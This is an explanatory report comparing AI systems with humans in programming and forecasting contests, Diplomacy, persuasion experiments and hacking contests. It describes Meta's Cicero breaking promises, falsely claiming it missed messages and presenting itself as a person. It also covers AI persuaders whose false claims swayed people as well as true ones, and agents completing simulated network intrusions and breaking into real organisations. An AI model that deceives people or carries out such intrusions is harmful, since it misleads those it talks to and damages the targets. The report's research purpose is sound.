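4. It repeats these steps many times, accepting fewer harmful changes as it goes.

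The contestant has to decide which changes the program should try and how to make each step fast. Experiments help with both, so a system that can write and test many programs at once has an advantage.

### From second place to first

In the 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model competed for ten hours without human help and led for most of that time. The Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his score as about 1.81 trillion points and the model's as 1.65 trillion, a margin of 9.5%. The model finished ahead of the other 11 human finalists. OpenAI, which sponsored the event and had once employed Dębiak, did not reveal which model it used. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes the model as specially adapted.

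OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). But that September they solved all 12 problems from the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a competition for university teams. No human team solved all 12, and the result would have won the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 11 and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. The models could run their code but had no internet access, an OpenAI researcher told Willison (2025).

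In December 2025, ALE-Agent became the first AI system to win a live heuristic contest, according to its developer, the Japanese company Sakana AI. It finished ahead of 804 human entrants in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. Entrants had four hours to plan production in an imaginary factory, where some machines make apples and others make more machines. ALE-Agent took the lead with its first submission, two hours into the contest. It lost the lead to the eventual runner-up, then regained it about half an hour after its first submission and kept it to the end.

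ALE-Agent is software that directs general-purpose models. It called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro a combined 4,773 times, or about 20 times a minute, and the whole run cost about $1,300. Its final program assigned value to machines that were not yet running, which helped it build good starting plans. It then used simulated annealing, with some changes that rebuilt whole sections of a plan at once. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, hadn't anticipated this and had expected language models to struggle. After reading the logs, he still thought people reasoned more accurately about the starting plan, and he credited the win to the huge number of trials combined with the models' reasoning.

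ALE-Agent won a four-hour heuristic programming contest, but the rating Sakana AI calculated from all of the agent's contests would have placed it 66th among AtCoder's active users.

### The 2026 finals

The 2026 heuristic final gave people more time. It lasted two days, with no submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m., and contestants had to wait at least five minutes between submissions (AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026)). The organisers also chose a problem that they thought would suit humans. OpenAI's system still won, and Dębiak wrote that it had "completely demolished human competitors". He told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, although he stressed that this was hard to predict. His guess is more informative than a percentage lead, because the size of that lead depends on how the problem is scored.

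In the algorithm division the next day, contestants had seven hours for five problems. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists their values as 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300. The best human scored 4,300, which requires solving both 900-point problems and one of the 2,500-point problems. No human solved problem C, worth 1,500 points, or problem E.

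The system solved the three easier problems in less than an hour but needed about three hours for problem D and longer for E. Borys Minaiev, an OpenAI researcher and former ICPC champion, said that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had tried before. Dębiak thought the slow progress was notable because earlier models either solved a problem quickly or made no progress at all.

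One contest is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a 4,000-point lead over a field this strong, especially the day after a clear win in the other division. The system was probably superhuman at this kind of contest, where the problems are stated precisely and a program can be checked automatically. Minaiev described it as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a little extra software for using more computing power, and said it had no internet access. OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each competition, so this one was closer to a general-purpose model than to a narrow system like KataGo.

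### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting tournaments also give every entrant the same questions, but nobody knows the answers until later. One question on the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026, and the answer turned out to be yes. Suppose that a team of AI systems had given this an 80% chance and a team of people 60%. To compare two teams, Metaculus uses the formula

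score = 100 × ln(first team's probability / second team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. The AI team would score 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or about +28.8. If the answer had been no, the relevant probabilities would have been 20% and 40%, and the AI team would have scored −69.3. Its bolder forecast pays off on average only if the true chance of a yes is above about 71%, so exaggerating one's confidence is a losing strategy.

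With more entrants, Metaculus calculates a peer score, which compares each forecaster with all the others. If a third forecaster had said 40%, the one who said 80% would score 28.8 against one rival and 69.3 against the other, for an average of 49.0. The other two would average 5.9 and −54.9. The three scores add up to zero, so a forecaster can score above zero only by being more accurate than the others on average. On questions that stay open for weeks, the peer score covers the whole period, which rewards forecasters who are right early.

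### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions for people and AI systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In the summer 2025 edition, a Metaculus system running Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 (*AI Forecasting in 2026*). In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and an AI system from the start-up Preseen came third. Metaculus users then gave AI a 15% chance of winning that summer's edition.

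An AI system won the forecasting contest on 5 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. Entrants forecast things such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. They earned the most points by staying closest to the truth for longest, which is consistent with the peer score. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

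Hindustan Times does not give Liang's winning margin. With about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, any winner was probably lucky as well as skilful. Liang's system was also leading a separate competition for AI systems at the time, so luck is less likely to explain everything. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and were competing for shares of a $5,000 prize. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

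### Professionals and crowds

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison with ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site. It picks the ten best AI systems using a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions cannot affect the selection. It then combines each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. The table, from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, shows the AI team's average score per question against the professionals.

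| Tournament | AI team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

A score of −20 means that the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. The latest tournament used 99 questions, and Metaculus would need more than 800 to distinguish a gap that small from zero. The result is therefore consistent with a slight lead for either side, and with a published prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters.

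The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the AI systems had an hour and a half. Metaculus (2026) reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but that many of the AI team's wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. Combining forecasts evidently helped the AI systems more than the professionals, perhaps because the systems' errors partly cancelled out.

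The median forecast of all Metaculus users is another demanding standard, as it has ranked among the site's ten best forecasters over every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI models would overtake this crowd by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten reports that in May, models without special forecasting software were still approaching the crowd's level. The specialised systems that do well in the Cup are ahead of those models.

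Another benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed that the two groups were now about equal. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single round in 2024. AI systems have answered newer questions since then, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its point about the human scores is correct, since nobody has repeated the superforecasters' round.

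Another problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. That price is already a good estimate. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the price they were given. Similar scores for AI systems and humans on these questions may therefore show mainly that both stayed close to the market price.

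Betting real money is a tougher test, because every profitable bet takes money from someone who disagreed. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Part of his advantage was speed, as an AI system can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets. The result is impressive, but people who lose money with AI attract less attention. He also told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy money and others were now using similar systems.

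All these contests use questions that resolve within months. AI may be weaker at conditional forecasts, such as how a change in policy would affect crime. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found this weakness in a test about a year earlier and is preparing a new test.

### Parallel attempts and unknown costs

An AI system can follow thousands of lines of thought at once, while a human finalist at AtCoder can follow only one. The five-minute wait between submissions limits how often contestants see an official score, but not how many programs they can test privately. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how much computing power its 2026 system used, or whether the system kept working overnight during the heuristic final. If the system used a great deal of computing power, its victory is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer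 could get from a similar model.

In a conflict or a commercial rivalry, however, an opponent could run as many copies of a system as it could afford, so parallel attempts count as part of the system's ability. The humans would also work as a team. The 12 algorithm finalists solved only three of the five problems between them, but they were competing with one another. A team could have assigned people to the other two problems, C and E, from the start. No such programming match appears to have taken place. The Metaculus forecasting tournament did compare teams of ten, and the two sides were almost level.

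Costs are easier to compare in forecasting, and they strongly favour AI. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas the start-up FutureSearch supplies one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An organisation that needs hundreds of forecasts a day could therefore prefer AI even if the best professionals are still slightly more accurate.

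## Diplomacy, debate and persuasion

Players of the board game Diplomacy need help from rivals to win. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate planning system, played it online against people and scored about twice as much as its average opponent. Later tests suggest that it succeeded mainly through good tactics rather than persuasion. General-purpose models have since done better at persuasion. In recent experiments they changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters did, and raised more money than professional fundraisers.

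### Why Diplomacy players need one another

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. A player wins by holding more than half of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, where any promises they make are not binding, and then all reveal their orders at once.

Every unit has the same strength, and a unit can support another player's attack instead of moving. Suppose an English army holds Belgium, and France and Germany each have one army next to it. Neither can take Belgium alone. If France supports a German attack, the attack succeeds by two to one, but only Germany gains a supply centre, so France has to trust Germany to return the favour.

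Self-play alone doesn't teach a program to be a good ally, and it can also fail to teach it to bargain with people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Meta's researchers had already built a self-play program that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy. It did badly in games with several people, even when nobody could talk, because it didn't play as human allies expected.

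### How Cicero chose its orders and messages

Cicero went through five steps, and repeated them whenever it sent or received a message:

1. A network trained on human games predicted each player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planning algorithm adjusted these predictions on the assumption that players also look after their own interests. It then chose the orders for Cicero that worked best against them.
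3. For each conversation, the planner set an "intent". This consisted of Cicero's own planned orders and the orders it would most like the other player to give, out of those he might plausibly accept.
4. A language model wrote several possible messages to fit the intent. It had learned from 12.9 million messages that people had sent in earlier games.
5. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the intent or gave away useful information.

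The adjustment in step 2 makes the probability of an action proportional to

(how often people choose it) × e^(value / λ)

where λ sets how much weight human habits get. Suppose people in a certain position attack 20% of the time and hold 80% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of an attack is 22%, close to the human habit. With λ at 0.1 it is 40%, and with λ at 0.02 it is 97%. Cicero gave human habits less weight when choosing its own orders than when predicting other people's.

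The intents made the messages more reliable. Diplomacy experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the plan nor the board.

### Forty games online

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

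Bakhtin and colleagues claim human-level play. The results support that claim but would not support one of superhuman play, since the league was not made up of champions. The format also suited a program, because a person might have to type messages to six other players in a five-minute negotiation. The opponents didn't know they were playing against an AI, so they had no reason to study it or unite against it.

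### Talk or tactics?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Cicero needed its language skills. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, where three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old human games. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centres compared with random ones (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

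In 24 later games, two to four people played against copies of Cicero, knowing that AI was taking part. Cicero won 20. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games even if every seat had an equal chance. The probability of their winning at least 20 would then have been about 1%. On average, Cicero also finished with more supply centres than people did in each of the seven positions.

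Before each negotiation, the human players entered the orders they intended to give. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a persuasion attempt as successful if the other player then switched to an order the sender had suggested. Human players persuaded other humans in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded them in 10.9%.

Cicero may have been less persuasive partly because people distrusted it. By the end of a game, they could usually tell which opponents were copies of Cicero. They marked about 5% of their own messages to it as lies, versus 2% of those to other people. The experiment shows that Cicero could win without persuading people very often, but it doesn't measure how persuasive Cicero was in 2022, because its opponents then took it for a person.

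Diplomacy players can also communicate through their moves. Meta built another program, Diplodocus, for a version of the game without messages. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, described a game he played against Diplodocus in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). The program repeatedly ordered its units to support his when this served no tactical purpose, which he took as an offer of friendship. When he left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack.

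### Was Cicero honest?

Meta's researchers described Cicero's messages as "largely honest". Zijlstra explained that lying in Diplomacy makes the victim less likely to believe the next message. When Cicero planned to betray someone, its filters usually rejected every honest message as harmful to the plan, so Cicero sent nothing. The next turn it often apologised for not having seen the other player's message in time, and people often forgave it.

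*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, rejects Meta's description of Cicero. It cites games in which Cicero made a promise it never intended to keep or broke an agreement, and a message that presented Cicero as a person with a girlfriend.

Both accounts fit the evidence. Cicero's plans could change after it made a promise, and its filter for contradictory messages caught only 65% of them in a test. The excuse about the missed message was also false. But Wongkamjan and colleagues detected broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. These rates are rough, because about half of the broken commitments their detector reported were false alarms. Cicero was probably more honest than its opponents, but not consistently honest.

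### General-purpose models at Diplomacy

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reported that in early 2025 most language models could not complete even a minimal Diplomacy exercise. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) then enabled ordinary models to complete full games by describing the board in more detail and listing every legal move. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Even with the list, the models gave invalid orders 6–14% of the time.

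OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. In games without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, worth about three supply centres. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that friendly relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. Instructions also made a large difference. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games with basic instructions and 9 of 10 when told to attack relentlessly.

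As in the Werewolf tests, all the players were models. No one appears to have published a series of Diplomacy games between current general-purpose models and people, so it is unclear whether these models have caught up with Cicero. In games between people, talking does seem to help. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that winners discussed moves, built rapport and used other negotiation tactics more often than losers. This was also true when comparing players with the same number of supply centres, but part of the reason may be that trusted players get more chances to talk.

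### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They recruited 6,923 people to be persuaded and recorded 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, funded the work, and five of the eight authors are affiliated with it.

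The first three experiments measured political opinions. A participant rated her agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, using three scales from 0 to 100. She then exchanged text messages with a person or a language model, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect by comparison with that group.

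The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to persuade by providing information. They competed against four groups of people:

- 132 ordinary members of an online survey panel.
- 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.
- 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They included four world champions and 11 continental champions.
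- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

The debaters chose the ten proposals by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for bonuses and prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point.

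The table gives effects in points on the 100-point scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

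The last row compares the coached debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment. On that basis, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters themselves improved by about one point, which could be due to chance.

AI also did better with people who initially opposed the proposal, winning over 48% of them, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. No human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. The best, a coached debater, was four points behind.

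The debaters and the AI tried to persuade different people, so they competed to change opinions without ever debating each other. An earlier AI system did debate professionals directly, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that it could not match the professionals' rhetorical performance.

### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

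Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6), a difference of 14.7 pence (11.3 to 18.1). The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect was estimated imprecisely. The canvassers also had to type, although they normally speak to people.

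Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

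Participants may have been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this would be unlikely to last for months. Their argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but most of the original 12.9 points did not last. The donations are better evidence against this explanation, because people gave up real money, though never more than a pound.

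### Two earlier experiments

Two controlled studies had already compared language models with people in live conversation. In one, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), participants had short online debates of several rounds with either a person or GPT-4. Some of these opponents received personal information about the participant. In the published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds than a human opponent of moving a participant towards its side (95% interval 26% to 161%). Without that information, its odds were 22% higher, but the interval ran from −16% to 77%, so it may have had no advantage.

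*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with quiz questions instead of opinions. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

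Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the right answer, Claude's lead was only 3.5 percentage points (0.8 to 6.1), because participants mostly got those questions right anyway. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, Claude succeeded 45.7% of the time and human persuaders 35.4%, a lead of 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8). Claude's influence weakened during the quiz, while the human persuaders' influence did not.

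GPT-4 without personal information was not clearly better than untrained opponents, while models from 2025 and 2026 clearly beat champions. Newer models may well be more persuasive, but the studies measured different things. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that circumstances such as the topic explain much of the variation between earlier comparisons, some of which favoured people.

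### Why the models were more persuasive

The best-supported explanation for AI systems' persuasiveness is the amount of information they supply. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

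The researchers then limited the AI's messages to about the length and speed of the debaters' messages. Its claims fell to about 12 per conversation, its effect fell by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), and it tied with the coached debaters. Participants rated its arguments weaker and said they learned less. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only by about half as much. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the AI's behaviour themselves. But they changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

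The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they made fewer than five per conversation, but they still matched an AI that made 12. Each human claim may have been more persuasive, or people may have persuaded in ways that the number of claims doesn't measure.

Evidence that tailoring arguments helps is weaker. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. Their *Author Correction* (2026) gives the difference as 49% higher odds, with an interval from −3% to 128%, so the difference is no longer significant. Personal information may still help GPT-4, but the study was too small to show it. Personal information did not measurably help the human debaters.

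Liu and colleagues suggested that models persuade by sounding more certain. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this in the conversations from their experiments and found that the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did. *Artificial Influence* (2023) had listed other possible advantages, such as writing many replies and choosing the best, or never getting tired. The human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments showed no sign of tiring, so fatigue doesn't explain the AI's lead there.

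### Persuasive claims that are false

Hackenburg and colleagues used software to extract factual claims and check them against the web, and found that false claims were about as strongly associated with a change of opinion as true ones. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with the feeling that the other side had lied. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

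In the quiz, Claude raised participants' scores when it argued for correct answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive AI could leave people better informed, but argue that this depends mostly on the companies that build and deploy it, because its audience can't reliably filter out its mistakes.

### Willing listeners and absent opponents

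All these participants had agreed to take part and were paid for their attention. Outside a study, getting a voter to read a stranger's messages for 14 minutes may be harder than changing her mind once she does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead held in people's first session and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, so it doesn't depend on one kind of volunteer. They acknowledge that people who would never choose such a conversation might respond differently.

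Typing also held the human persuaders back. They couldn't paste in prepared material or start writing while they waited for a reply. A debater can say 200 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54, so a spoken contest would remove much of the AI's advantage in volume, unless the AI could also speak. Hackenburg and colleagues point to studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but those studies didn't test whether speech helps people against AI. No one tested persuaders whom the listener already trusts, such as friends or doctors.

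Salvi and colleagues' participants argued back themselves, but none of these experiments included a second persuader to answer the AI's claims or point out the false ones, as an opponent would in an election or a courtroom. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* suggests that even attacking the AI's credibility can help an opponent. In that study, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting misconceptions about economics when people perceived it as politically biased. A human opponent who also used an AI might cancel much more of the advantage.

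Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also had little at stake, only an opinion on a policy or part of a £1 bonus. The experiments did not test whether AI could persuade people to act against their own interests. The quiz comes closest, since participants lost money by following bad advice, but they believed the answer was right. Persuading someone to hand over her savings or ignore an obvious danger is a different task. One obstacle may be that people learn to distrust the AI, since Claude's influence in the quiz shrank as participants got more chances to find out that its advice was unreliable.

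## Computer intrusion: hacking contests, test networks and real targets

In most tests of AI hacking, nobody defends the network, just as nobody answered the AI's claims in the persuasion experiments. AI agents, models that use software tools over many steps without human direction, have improved quickly under these conditions. The best hacking machine finished last against human teams in 2016, but in 2026 agents finished at or near the top of some contests. Models also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Agents broke into real organisations that year as well.

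### Flags and ranges

In a capture-the-flag contest, organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, behind a security flaw in a program or website. A team that exploits the flaw can read the flag and submit it for points. Most of these contests are races, like the programming contests at AtCoder. Every team gets the same challenges, and if two teams solve the same number, the faster one ranks higher. In the main contest at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, teams also steal flags from one another's systems, so they have to repair their own while attacking everyone else's.

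A cyber range is a simulated network of computers. Attackers have to use what they find on one machine to reach the next, so a range tests whether they can sustain a long attack, while a typical flag challenge tests one skill.

### Mayhem, 2016

DARPA held the first hacking tournament between machines in August 2016. More than 100 groups registered, according to Brumley (2018), whose company ForAllSecure built the winner, and seven reached the final. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes 96 rounds over about nine hours. The machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, attack their rivals' copies and repair their own without human help. They used no language models. One of their main techniques was fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which make it crash.

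The scoring multiplied each machine's points by how well it kept its programs running, so a machine lost many points if its repair blocked an attack but broke the program. According to Communications of the ACM, ForAllSecure's machine, Mayhem, won with 270,042 points, about 3% more than the runner-up.

Mayhem then entered the main DEF CON contest against 14 human teams and finished last, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555. But it was only 1,321 points behind the team in 14th place, and LegitBS (2016), the group that ran the contest, noted that Mayhem had pulled ahead of human teams many times during play.

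### Language models enter the contests

Shapira (2026), in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*, describes from a regular contest player's viewpoint how current agents work. A language model reads the challenge, examines the files with ordinary security tools and proposes an explanation of the flaw. It then tests the explanation and revises its plan based on the result. A good agent also records failed attempts, because otherwise it tends to repeat them. Its developers can run many copies at once, each trying a different idea.

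*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports on two March 2025 contests that their organisation, Palisade Research, opened to AI developers. Anthropic entered its model Claude in several other contests that year. In 2026, the company Veria Labs entered BSidesSF, a contest in San Francisco, with a system that ran several models on each challenge.

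| Contest | Best AI entrant | Teams | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans, March 2025 | CAI | 403 | 19 of 20 | 20th |
| Cyber Apocalypse, March 2025 | CAI | 8,129 | 20 of 62 | 859th |
| Airbnb, June 2025 | Claude | About 180 | 15 of 30 | 39th |
| BSidesSF, 2026 | Veria Labs | 688 | 52 of 52 | 1st |

The AI vs. Humans contest lasted 48 hours. Four of the seven agents each solved 19 challenges, and they worked about as fast as the best human teams, some of whose members had years of international experience. CAI finished 20th of 403 registered teams, which put it in the top 5%, but only 158 teams solved anything, and among those it was in the top 13%. Petrov and Volkov had also chosen challenges that suited the agents, since none required connecting to another machine.

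About two thirds of the Cyber Apocalypse challenges did require such connections. Palisade's best agent, whose software was not designed for them, fell from solving 19 of 20 challenges to solving 5 of 62. CAI did better, finishing in the top 11% of registered teams. Petrov and Volkov estimated from this contest that agents had an even chance of solving a challenge that took the median participant about an hour.

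Claude's result in Airbnb's contest shows how much a ranking can depend on when it is measured. Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place. Over the next two days it solved only two more, and human teams overtook it. It solved nothing that year in PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifying round, two of the hardest contests.

Veria Labs placed first on a tie-break among 16 teams that solved every challenge, so the challenges were too easy to separate the best teams. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) tested 12 combinations of models and software on the new challenges from a live contest. The best combination would have finished second among the human teams, at a cost of $96.32. Advanced agents needed about a fifth of the teams' total running time.

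New challenges matter because solutions to old ones are often online, so a model may have learned them. Shapira cites a test called CTFusion, in which the success rate was 14.4% on published challenges and 6.3% in live contests.

Human and AI teams are also becoming harder to tell apart. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team, but 17 of the top 25 teams used agents (Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Experts using AI tools also won a car-hacking contest at DEF CON in August 2026. They beat 83 teams and finished every challenge in 25 of the 50 hours allowed, according to a press release from the winning company, AUTOCRYPT (2026).

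Blue Water, an alliance of several human teams, won the main DEF CON contest that month with 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797. Georgia Tech had nine people on the winning team, and its account mentions no AI entrant. No fully autonomous system built on a language model appears to have repeated Mayhem's test, so it is unclear where today's best agent would finish against expert teams that both attack and defend.

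### A 32-step attack on an undefended network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to stealing data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Each model normally gets ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with those from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

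| Model | Results published | Attempts that finished | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By July, four closed models (those whose developers keep the internal settings private) had finished the range. The two best results were 6 and 7 out of 10.

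Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still beat the earlier one by at least three successes about 13% of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement, because the first version could not finish it and the later one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

None of these ranges had live defenders or common security tools, and models weren't penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that its tests don't establish whether it could attack well-defended ones.

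An attacker in an undefended range can also keep trying. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. A full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so repeating it is cheap. If defenders caught the attacker and shut him out for good in half of his attempts, and another 20% failed unnoticed, his chance of ever succeeding would be 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%, even with unlimited attempts. The real figures are unknown, but defenders can make repeated attempts much less useful without making any single attempt much harder.

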